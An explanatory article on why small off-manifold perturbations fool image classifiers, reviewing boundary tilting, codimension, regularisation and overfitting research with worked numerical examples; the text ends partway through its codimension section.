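# Boundary tilting and codimension: why small perturbations off the data manifold fool classifiers

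## What are adversarial examples, data manifolds and off-manifold directions?

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but labels an altered copy "ostrich", even though the two look the same to any person. Researchers have known about this since 2013, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews the main theories of the cause and finds no consensus. Two of those theories are geometric and closely linked. One, boundary tilting, concerns the angle at which a classifier's dividing surface cuts through the data. The other is based on codimension, the number of independent directions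 in which an image can leave the data.

### Perturbations and their size

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. We can treat this list as a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates. A perturbation is another list of 3,072 numbers to add to it.

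Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The usual limits for an attacker on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity (every colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps) or 0.5 in L2. Bunzel (2026) uses these limits to compare defended models in *VanillaBench*. The two limits allow quite different perturbations. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, while an L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each coordinate by only 2.3 steps.

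Neither norm matches human perception very well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the L-infinity norm gives a change in one corner pixel the same size as the same change in every pixel. They use the L2 norm because the perturbation then follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. They think the choice of norm matters little in practice beyond setting this direction.

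### Boundaries, weight vectors and gradients

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. For example, a linear classifier with two classes multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the score w · x + b, where w is the vector of weights. Its boundary is the flat surface on which the score is zero, and the weight vector is perpendicular to that surface.

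In L2, the shortest path to the boundary runs along w, and its length is the absolute value of the score divided by the L2 norm of w. In L-infinity, the best attack changes every coordinate by the same amount ε, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. The ε needed to reach the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose that all 3,072 weights have absolute value 0.01 and that some image has a score of 0.9. The L2 distance to the decision boundary is then 0.9 / 0.554, or about 1.62, so an attacker limited to 0.5 fails. The L-infinity distance is 0.9 / 30.72, or about 0.029. That is about 7.5 steps out of 255, so an attacker allowed 8 steps succeeds.

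A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like a linear classifier, with the input gradient in place of w. The input gradient lists how fast the network's output (or its training loss) changes as each input coordinate changes. A large gradient suggests that a small perturbation could change the network's answer, but it doesn't prove this, because the slope may flatten out before the answer changes, as Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) note in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*.

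### The puzzle

Neural networks can separate image classes with high test accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of the images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly after an attacker perturbs each one, is 0% when perturbations are limited to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. So every image the network gets right has a misclassified neighbour that looks almost the same to a person.

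Adversarial training makes a network more robust to such attacks but less accurate on clean images. The network learns from inputs perturbed to raise the network's loss, within a small ball around each training point. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Attacks still lower the robust model's accuracy by about 18 points, to 75.28%.

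Random noise does not have this effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values valid. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example very close to the original.

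Their figures for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, show that adversarial perturbations cause far more errors than larger random noise. A small network with a test error of 1.54% misclassified every training image after perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square), an L2 length of about 1.8. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, about 1.5 times as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images.

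Tanay and Griffin call this the adversarial examples paradox. The classes seem to be well separated and, at the same time, to touch everywhere.

### Two early answers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might occupy "pockets" so improbable that no test set ever includes one, yet so dense that one lies next to every test image, like the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin turned this analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, correctly if the number is irrational and wrongly if it is rational. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. A classifier can therefore have perfect test accuracy and still have an adversarial example next to every input. The analogy doesn't explain why training a network would produce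 such a rule.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linearity causes adversarial examples, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In the example with 3,072 weights, each coordinate moves the score by only 0.0003, but together they move it by 0.9. In general, a perturbation of size ε on each of n coordinates with average absolute weight m shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift grows with n while the L-infinity norm stays at ε.

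If networks are nearly linear too, one step along the sign of the input gradient should fool them, and it did. For a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, such a step raised the error from 1.6% to 99%, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

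The experimental results hold, but Tanay and Griffin found a gap in the argument. If the number of pixels n grows while the weights and pixels keep the same typical values, the score w · x grows along with the shift, so their ratio does not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, over fifty times as many, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had a test error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

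They also built a pair of classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so the only way to change its answer is to change the right half so much that a person's answer would change too. Linearity is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks that take many small steps work better than attacks that take one, which is hard to reconcile with a network that is linear around each image.

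### Data manifolds

Neither early answer depends on where in pixel space the images lie. The geometric explanations start there.

Locating a point in a room takes three numbers, but locating a point on a sheet of paper hanging in that room takes only two, its distance across the sheet and its distance up. The room's three is the ambient dimension, d, and the paper's two is the intrinsic dimension, k. The codimension is d minus k, which here is one. At any point on the paper, two independent directions run along the sheet, called tangent directions, and one points straight out of it, called the normal direction. A thread in the same room has intrinsic dimension one and codimension two, so it has two independent normal directions.

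If the paper curls, locating a speck on it still takes two numbers, so the intrinsic dimension stays at two, but the tangent directions differ from place to place. Such a smooth object, curled or flat, is called a manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes the tangent space as the flat space that touches the manifold at a point and best approximates it nearby. If the manifold is a flat linear subspace, the tangent space is the manifold itself.

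The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far lower than that of the ambient space. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) repeats two common arguments for the hypothesis in the case of images. Pixel values drawn at random almost never form a picture, so pictures must occupy a tiny part of the space. Small changes in brightness or contrast turn each picture into many similar ones, so pictures are connected to one another. The paper notes that the hypothesis is still controversial.

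They also estimated the dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. On a sheet of dimension k, doubling the radius multiplies that number by about 2 to the power k. As a check, they ran the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten. For real datasets, the estimates vary with the number of neighbours counted, from 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates.

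If the CIFAR-10 data manifold has about 26 dimensions, an image has about 26 tangent directions and 3,046 normal ones. A sheet of paper in a room has only one normal direction, so that picture is not much of a guide here.

The data may not form a single manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that many image collections are better described as a union of separate manifolds, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume a separate manifold for each class. Noise also spreads data in every direction. When Pope and colleagues added random noise of a given dimension to images, the resulting data had at least that dimension. Cameras add noise too, which is why data are said to lie "on or near" a manifold.

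Any perturbation splits into a part tangent to the data manifold and a part normal to it. An off-manifold perturbation moves the input away from the manifold, mainly in normal directions. The manifold's tubular neighbourhood is the set of all points within a distance ε of it. Around the sheet of paper, this is a slab of thickness 2ε. The slab has three dimensions although the paper has two, and likewise the neighbourhood of an image manifold extends in all 3,072 dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an adversarial example as a point in the tubular neighbourhood of one class to which the classifier gives a different label.

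### Counting directions by variance

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural images, so experimenters use principal component analysis to approximate its normal directions. This method finds the direction in which a dataset varies most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as coordinates. The last directions, in which the data vary very little, are the low-variance directions, and experimenters use these in place of the normal directions.

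Melamed and colleagues carried this out on two whole datasets:

| Dataset | Coordinates | Components for 90% of the variance | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

Images vary little along most directions in pixel space. In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 directions with the least variance together account for 5% of the total. A typical one has about one five-hundredth the variance of a typical direction among the top 98, so the data's spread along it is about 23 times narrower.

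The CIFAR-10 images lie near a flat 216-dimensional subspace, but no such subspace contains them all, so a theorem that assumes data lie exactly on a subspace applies to them only approximately.

Neither 98 nor 216 is the intrinsic dimension. For example, the curve in 100 coordinates whose point at time t is (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 50t, sin 50t) has intrinsic dimension one. But its coordinates all have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so principal component analysis needs 90 components to capture 90% of the variance. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe a family of manifolds that don't fit in any lower-dimensional flat subspace.

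If the image manifold curves, we would expect a gap like the one between 98 components and a neighbour-based estimate of 13 to 26, though part of this gap may come from the estimates. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux found that neighbour methods tend to underestimate the dimension when it is large. Either way, the codimension of CIFAR-10 is in the thousands.

Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting explanation is that a decision boundary can separate the data correctly and still lie very close to them, because the boundary tilts towards directions in which the data hardly vary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's codimension explanation is that a low-dimensional data manifold in a high-dimensional space has many directions leading off it, and a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold but wrong at many points close to it.

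## How can a classifier be accurate while its boundary lies next to the data?

A classifier's accuracy depends only on where its decision boundary crosses the data manifold, but the boundary also extends far beyond the manifold. Tanay and Griffin observe that, off the manifold, the boundary may extend directly away from the images or lie close to them. If it lies close to them, a small perturbation off the manifold is enough to change the classifier's output.

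Random noise rarely pushes an image across a nearby boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). If the boundary lies 0.1 from an image, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a perturbation of length 0.1, while random noise needs one of about 5.5. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' results with random noise.

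Tanay and Griffin developed the idea for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, so one angle describes how far the boundary tilts.

### Projected images and mirror images

A linear classifier for two classes of images, I and J, gives each image x the score d(x) = x · c + c0, where c is a weight vector of length 1 and c0 is a constant. Because c has length 1, the score is the signed distance from x to the boundary, negative on the side of class I and positive on the side of class J.

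The projected image of x is x − d(x)c, the nearest point on the boundary. The mirror image is x − 2d(x)c, which lies the same distance from the boundary on the other side. The classifier is as confident about the mirror image as about x, but assigns it to the other class.

If a classifier has no adversarial examples, the projected image of any member x of I ought to look halfway between the two classes. The projected image is the midpoint between x and its mirror image, so the mirror image must belong to J. Likewise, the mirror image of every member of J must belong to I. Mirroring an image twice returns the original, so these two requirements together give Tanay and Griffin's condition for having no adversarial examples, which is that the mirror images of I are exactly the class J, and vice versa.

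Their half-noise images meet this condition. Reflecting an image from the black class across the boundary turns its right half white and leaves the noise unchanged, so the result is a valid member of the white class.

Hardly any real pair of classes would pass this test. For example, reflecting a handwritten 3 in a flat boundary doesn't give a well-formed 7. Tanay and Griffin count every mirror image that doesn't belong to the other class as an adversarial example, however far it is from the original. Because this definition includes large, obvious changes, they also need a measure of how severe each case is.

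### Adversarial strength is an angle

The nearest centroid classifier assigns an input to the class whose mean image is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two mean images, i and j, at right angles to the line joining them. It is the only boundary that makes i and j mirror images of each other. No other linear classifier can be free of adversarial examples, and for most pairs of classes even this one has some.

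For any other boundary, Tanay and Griffin compare two distances. One is how far the mirror image of i lands from j, where it ideally would be. The other is how far it lands from i, where it started. Adversarial strength is the angle whose tangent is the first distance divided by the second:

s = arctan( |j − m(i)| / |i − m(i)| ), where m(i) is the mirror image of i.

The strength is zero if the mirror image of i is j. It approaches a right angle if the mirror image is very close to i, in which case a tiny change to a typical image reverses the classifier's prediction.

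Let the origin be halfway between the two means, and let L be half the distance between them. Let b be the weight vector of the nearest centroid classifier, also of length 1. Then the means are i = −Lb and j = Lb. The deviation angle δ is the angle between c and b. Suppose the boundary passes midway between the means, so c0 = 0.

The score of i is −L cos δ, so its mirror image is 2L cos δ away in the direction c. The line from i to j has length 2L, and its component along c also has length 2L cos δ. The mirror image therefore differs from j only by the component perpendicular to c, which has length 2L sin δ. Dividing this distance by the distance from i to its mirror image gives tan δ, so the strength is δ.

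If the boundary doesn't pass midway between the classes, the strength also depends on the offset r = c0/L. It becomes arctan(√(sin²δ + r²) / (cos δ − r)) for class I, and the same expression with cos δ + r in the denominator for class J. (The paper's main text swaps these two signs relative to its own derivation, which makes no difference when r is zero.) With no tilt and r = 0.9, the strength is about 84° for class I and 25° for class J. So an untilted boundary can lie close to the data, but only to one class at a time, and any spread in that class then puts some of its members on the wrong side. Tanay and Griffin set this case aside and take r to be roughly zero.

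Tanay and Griffin's follow-up paper, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), relates the angle δ to the distance between the images and the boundary. Over a training set with equally many images of each class, the average distance is L cos δ, with distances counted as negative for misclassified images. This holds for any offset, because whatever an offset adds to the distance on one side it removes on the other. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, which fits their earlier result that enlarging the digits made no difference.

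### Tilting a boundary without changing any label

In a two-dimensional example, the mean of one class is at −1 on the horizontal axis and the mean of the other is at +1. The images vary a little along this axis and not at all along the vertical one, which might be the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every image. The nearest centroid classifier's weight vector points along the horizontal axis, and its boundary is the vertical line through the origin.

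Now rotate the weight vector by an angle θ towards the vertical axis, keeping the boundary through the origin. An image at the point (x, 0) had a score of x, and now has a score of x cos θ. For every tilt below 90° the cosine is positive, so the score keeps its sign and the image keeps its label. The distance to the boundary shrinks all the same:

| Tilt | Distance from each class mean to the boundary | Part of the shortest perturbation along the data | Part along the flat axis | Labels changed |
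|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.433 | none |
| 85° | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.087 | none |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0.017 | none |

At 89° the boundary still crosses the horizontal axis at the origin, but at an angle of only 1°, so it runs almost parallel to the data. The perturbation needed to reach it is nearly 60 times shorter than for the nearest centroid classifier. That perturbation is almost purely vertical, and the images in both classes do not vary in the vertical direction. No test set drawn from these two classes could distinguish the 89° classifier from the untilted one.

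Tanay and Griffin show that this works from any starting point. Suppose a classifier already deviates from the nearest centroid classifier by 30° because this improves its accuracy. If it then tilts by θ towards a flat direction perpendicular to b and c, the cosine of its new deviation angle is cos θ × cos 30°, so θ = 85° gives a deviation of about 85.7°. If the data have a flat direction, then for every linear classifier that separates the two means, there is another that gives the same answers on all the data and has adversarial examples of nearly maximal strength.

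### How many labels change when the data vary a little

If the data vary slightly along the direction of tilt, some labels do change. Tanay and Griffin give an exact formula for data that follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary. Let α be the tilt before, β the tilt after, and ρ the spread of the data along the low-variance direction divided by their spread along the other direction in the plane of the tilt. (Spread here is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.) The share of points whose label changes is

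(1/π) × [arctan(ρ tan β) − arctan(ρ tan α)].

In a round cloud of data, where ρ = 1, two boundaries that cross at the centre at an angle θ enclose two wedges. The points in the wedges change label when one boundary replaces the other, and they make up a share θ/π of the cloud. For example, a tilt from 9° to 81° relabels 72/180 of the points, or 40%. If the cloud is narrow in one direction, we can stretch it until it is round. Stretching turns an angle with tangent t into an angle with tangent ρt, which gives the formula.

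In the paper's example, the variance along the low-variance direction is one millionth of the variance along the other, so ρ is 0.001. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle (9° to 81°) then changes the label of 0.2% of the points, while the points' average distance to it falls by a factor of about six.

By the same formula, with ρ still at 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 89° changes 1.8% of the labels, and tilting it to 89.9° changes about 17%. The fraction also grows with ρ. A typical low-variance direction of CIFAR-10 has about one five-hundredth of the variance of a typical high-variance one, so ρ is about 0.045. Tilting from 9° to 81° between two such directions would change about 8.5% of labels, and tilting to 60° about 2%. These figures are too high for well-separated classes, which leave few points near the boundary, because the formula assumes a single cloud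 that is densest there. They still suggest that a large tilt towards an average low-variance direction of natural images would noticeably raise the test error, and that tilting that far with little loss of accuracy requires the very narrowest directions.

Tanay and Griffin reach this limit with a different argument. If a class mean were less than one standard deviation from the boundary, measured along c, a substantial share of the class would fall on the wrong side. The mean must therefore be further away than that if the classifier is accurate, so the boundary can come very close to the data only along a direction in which the data vary little.

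### Types 0, 1 and 2

Tanay and Griffin base their classification of adversarial examples on the difference between tilting that improves a classifier and tilting that doesn't. They plot every linear classifier by its deviation angle and its error rate. The nearest centroid classifier has a deviation angle of zero and usually a mediocre error rate. Tilting the boundary towards directions that help to tell the classes apart lowers the error, until it reaches the lowest rate that any linear classifier can achieve. They use the term "label boundary" for the classifier that achieves this rate with the smallest deviation angle.

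Type 0 adversarial examples are those of the nearest centroid classifier, and they exist because the two classes are not mirror images of each other. Type 1 examples affect classifiers whose deviation angle is no larger than that of the label boundary. For these classifiers, lowering the error rate may require accepting stronger adversarial examples. Type 2 examples affect classifiers that deviate further than the label boundary does. The extra tilt has no benefit, since some other linear classifier makes no more errors and has weaker adversarial examples.

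Tanay and Griffin thought that the adversarial examples in Goodfellow and colleagues' work were of two kinds. The weight vector of the linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s looks much like the average 3 minus the average 7, as a nearest centroid classifier's would, and the perturbations that fool it are easy to see. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet was barely visible and looked like random noise, as type 2 perturbations do in Tanay and Griffin's own experiments.

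The label boundary can deviate by any amount, so type 1 examples could be very strong on some problems. The label boundary also depends on the true data distribution, which we don't know, so in practice we can only compare a classifier with the best alternative found so far. To show that a real network's adversarial examples are type 2, we have to produce a more robust network that is at least as accurate.

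### Why a trained boundary would tilt

Every classifier has a tilted twin, but that doesn't explain why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute this to overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the training examples that do not recur in new data.

Suppose the data again lie along the horizontal axis, with class means at −1 and +1, and we add one stray training image that has the right-hand class's label but sits in the middle of the left-hand class, at −1 and 0.01 above the axis. A boundary through the origin, tilted by 89.7°, classifies every point correctly, including the stray one, but passes about 0.005 from both class means. Moving the boundary sideways doesn't help, because any line that classifies all the points correctly has to pass between the stray image and its neighbours 0.01 below. If the stray image lay exactly on the axis, no straight line could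 classify both it and its neighbours correctly.

Regularisation discourages such fits. The usual kind, called L2 regularisation or weight decay, penalises the length of the weight vector w during training. In their sequel, Tanay and Griffin explain that this affects the tilt through the loss function, even though w and 2w define the same boundary. The score of an image is its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of w, so this length sets the scale of distances in the loss.

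The hinge loss is max(1 − z, 0), where z is the score, taken as positive if the predicted label is right. If the weight vector has length 100, an image contributes to the loss only if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or within 0.01 of it. Training then fits those few images, whatever boundary angle that requires. If the weight vector has length 0.1, every image within 10 units contributes, and its loss falls steadily as it moves further onto the correct side. Training then lowers the total loss by making the average distance from the boundary as large as possible. This average is L cos δ, so it is largest when the deviation angle δ is zero. Weak regularisation therefore leads towards the smallest training error, and strong regularisation towards the nearest centroid classifier.

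Tanay and Griffin tested this with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained with this loss and a penalty on the length of its weight vector. A parameter C sets how much the loss counts relative to the penalty, so a low C means strong regularisation. Soft-margin training allows some errors on the training set, and hard-margin training allows none.

Their first test used the half-noise images, which have 100 × 100 pixels. On the clean version, the SVM finds the nearest centroid boundary. They then replaced 5% of the images in both classes with pure noise, which carries no information about the class. Even the best classifier gets half of these images wrong, for an overall error rate of 2.5%. The nearest centroid classifier achieves this rate, so tilting the boundary can't improve accuracy on this problem.

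With regularisation, the SVM had a training error of 2.2%, slightly below 2.5%, so it had overfitted a little. The deviation angle was 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3°. Without regularisation, the training error was 0% and the deviation angle was 0.97 of a right angle, or about 87°. The class means are about 67 apart in L2, so the average distance to the boundary falls from about 34 with regularisation to about 1.6 without it. Spread over 10,000 pixels, a perturbation of length 1.6 changes each pixel by about 4 of its 255 steps. Tanay and Griffin describe the perturbations as barely perceptible, high-frequency and meaningless, much like the one that fooled GoogLeNet, although this classifier is linear.

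So the hard-margin SVM had found a direction in 10,000-dimensional space that happened to separate the noise images in its training set but not new ones. An SVM maximises the smallest distance between any training image and the boundary, which here made the average distance very small.

The second test used the handwritten 3s and 7s of MNIST, with seven values of C from 0.00001 to 10. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from about 4° to about 83°. At 83°, the average distance to the boundary is one eighth of what the nearest centroid classifier would give. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. For the three largest values of C, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

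To find the direction of the tilt, they also applied principal component analysis to the part of the training data orthogonal to b, and sorted the 783 resulting directions by variance into 27 groups of 29. At moderate regularisation, the tilt lay mostly along high-variance directions. At the weakest regularisation levels, low-variance directions became more prominent and the weight vector began to look like random noise. At C = 0.01, where the test error was lowest, the weight vector's component along each group of directions was roughly proportional to the spread of the data along that group.

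The last five groups contain 145 flat directions, along which the digits don't vary at all. By the geometry above, a boundary could tilt into these directions without changing any label. Yet the SVM's weight vector had no component along them at any level of regularisation. Tanay and Griffin explain that overfitting needs some variance. A weight along a flat direction adds the same amount to every training image's score, so it cannot help separate the images. It does make the weight vector longer, so the regularisation penalty removes it.

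The worked example uses exactly flat directions, in which the data don't vary at all, to show that a boundary can tilt without changing how it classifies the data. An SVM that overfits instead tilts its boundary along directions in which the data vary a little. In a neural network, weights along flat directions can also be left over from random initialization, which is a different mechanism from overfitting.

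The sequel repeated the MNIST experiment for every pair of digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 levels of regularisation. Strong tilting depended on how hard the digits were to tell apart, and was a much bigger problem for 7s and 9s than for 0s and 1s. This is what one would expect if fitting difficult training images tilts the boundary.

### Regularisation in the wrong space

Type 2 adversarial examples seem to come from too little regularisation. Tanay and Griffin found that adding more works only if the penalty applies to weights on raw pixels.

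They trained the SVM on the same digits after two standard kinds of preprocessing. Pixelwise normalisation rescales each pixel to the same variance across the training set. Whitening does the same for each principal component. Both times they used the best-performing C, then converted the weight vector back into pixel space to measure its deviation angle.

After pixelwise normalisation, the deviation angle was 0.95 of a right angle, larger than at any level of regularisation on raw pixels. After whitening, it was a right angle to two decimal places. The distance between an image and its adversarial example was then of the order of 10⁻¹⁸, so small that random noise could also change the predicted class. Both classifiers still had error rates of only 1.2% and 1.5% on ordinary test digits, which Tanay and Griffin report as a slight improvement.

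Rescaling causes this. When a component is divided by its standard deviation σ, a weight of 1 on the rescaled component equals a weight of 1/σ on the original one. If σ is 0.001, the weight in pixel space is 1,000, but the penalty is still computed from a weight of 1. With whitening, rounding errors had left a trace of variance in components that should have had none, and these components dominated the weight vector. That extreme case is easily fixed by not rescaling components below a minimum variance.

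The whitening result also complicates the link between tilt and overfitting. Tanay and Griffin define adversarial examples as type 2 only if a less tilted classifier is at least as accurate. They call these examples type 2, but the less tilted classifiers they had trained on raw pixels were slightly less accurate. A classifier that meets the definition may well exist, but the experiment did not produce one.

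### Do deep networks have adversarial examples because they overfit?

Tanay and Griffin conjectured that the adversarial examples of deep networks are type 2, caused by overfitting through some non-linear equivalent of boundary tilting. Their evidence was the resemblance between the perturbations. They ran no experiments on deep networks in that paper, and said they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively, or whether that was possible. The whitening result gives a reason for this doubt, since a deep network computes its answer from features in its hidden layers, where distances needn't match pixel distances.

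Weight decay was the obvious first test of the conjecture. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a related penalty on an MNIST network, but a strong penalty stopped the network from learning and a weaker one gave no benefit. In a follow-up paper, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.1. The network with more weight decay had a lower test error (1.2% against 1.6%). Fooling it took larger perturbations that made more sense to a human eye, as the conjecture predicts. But they add that in their experience weight decay helps less as the model becomes more non-linear.

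Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that most adversarial examples seen in practice are type 2, and tested weight decay on linear and deep models. They started the linear classifier of 3s and 7s from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then trained it with weight decay. The attack that had produced a 99% error rate for Goodfellow and colleagues produced 59% on this classifier. The error on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%, which suggests that at least some of the original tilt was useful and therefore type 1.

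The gains were much smaller for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For L-infinity perturbations of up to 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and at most 6.8. For larger perturbations, the network without weight decay did better, though by then both misclassified most images. A much larger, adversarially trained network was more accurate than the weight-decayed one until the perturbations exceeded about 40/255.

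These modest gains don't refute the conjecture, because weight decay may be a poor way to prevent overfitting in a deep network. Experiments in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* indicate that its effect depends on the architecture and the training algorithm, and that in some settings it works by raising the effective learning rate. The argument about the scale of the loss also fails for many modern networks because they use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to zero mean and unit variance over a small batch of images. If we halve all the weights that feed such a unit, its normalised activation stays the same.

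The evidence from batch normalisation is more awkward. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. With it, test accuracy on clean images rose from 87.9% to 88.7% and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank by about one point, but accuracy under an L-infinity attack fell from 52.9% to 35.7%. In four pairs of pre-trained ImageNet networks, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by about one point and lowered accuracy under attack by 9 to 11 points (counting an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's top five).

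If overfitting means a gap between training and test accuracy, then here less overfitting went with less robustness. The result resembles what happened to the SVM after whitening, where rescaling to unit variance slightly improved the test error but made the tilt far worse. The two cases may not share a cause, though. Galloway and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of information about distances between inputs, and they did not measure whether the boundary tilts towards low-variance directions.

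A model can also fit its training set perfectly, including wrongly labelled examples, and still do well on new data, which is called benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found that this kind of overfitting harms robustness. They identified label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability and found several wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR. Ordinary networks fit essentially all of these labels, but adversarially trained networks fail to fit some of them.

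If a network memorises one picture of a cat as "truck", it also labels the region around that picture "truck", and a small change can move other nearby cat pictures into that region. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting uniformly random label errors guarantees adversarial vulnerability once the training set is large enough. Its experiments suggest that the label errors in real datasets do less damage than uniformly random ones.

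Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They argue that standard training favours simple boundaries, which may be less robust than complex ones, and they observed that adversarial training produces more complex boundaries. In the usual account of overfitting, by contrast, the boundary is too complex because it bends to fit stray points. A linear boundary can tilt without becoming more complex, so Tanay and Griffin's theory doesn't strictly depend on complexity, but they do assume in their proposed remedy that constraining the model will help.

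Overfitting is a problem in adversarial training. After a certain point, further training improves robustness on the training images but reduces it on test images, which is called robust overfitting. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjusted the strength of weight decay at every training step and report large improvements in robustness without extra data. Regularisation therefore does help deep networks, but here it was combined with adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that regularisation could make an ordinarily trained network robust.

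Hao and Zhang (2024) provide the closest theoretical test of the conjecture in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*. They study linear regression with more parameters than training examples, where the correct rule is itself robust. They prove that, in the benign setting, the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data exactly is always vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though its ordinary test error is small. They prove similar results for a simplified model of two-layer neural networks. This supports the conjecture in one respect, since fitting noise alone is enough to produce an accurate but fragile model.

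Hao and Zhang also studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. They show that under suitable conditions no single penalty strength makes both the ordinary error and the adversarial error small. Tanay and Griffin had hoped that a proper level of regularisation would remove type 2 adversarial examples without a loss of accuracy, as it did for their SVM on raw pixels. Nobody has found such a level for deep networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is about six percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one. This gap may reflect a real trade-off, which would make some of these adversarial examples type 1, or a classifier that is more robust and at least as accurate may exist but nobody has trained it yet.

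## Why does the number of off-manifold directions matter?

In the two-dimensional example, the boundary had to tilt by 85° towards a single flat direction before it came close to the data. The same total tilt can come from thousands of flat directions that each contribute very little.

Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 1 on one useful direction, along which the class means lie at −1 and +1, and a weight of 0.1 on each of n flat directions, in which every image has the value zero. The flat directions add nothing to any image's score, so the mean at +1 scores 1 for any n. But they increase the length of the weight vector to √(1 + 0.01n), which reduces the distance from that mean to the boundary to 1/√(1 + 0.01n).

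| Flat directions (n) | Deviation angle | L2 distance to the boundary | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 18° | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 72° | 0.30 | 0.0099 |
| 3,000 | 80° | 0.18 | 0.0033 |

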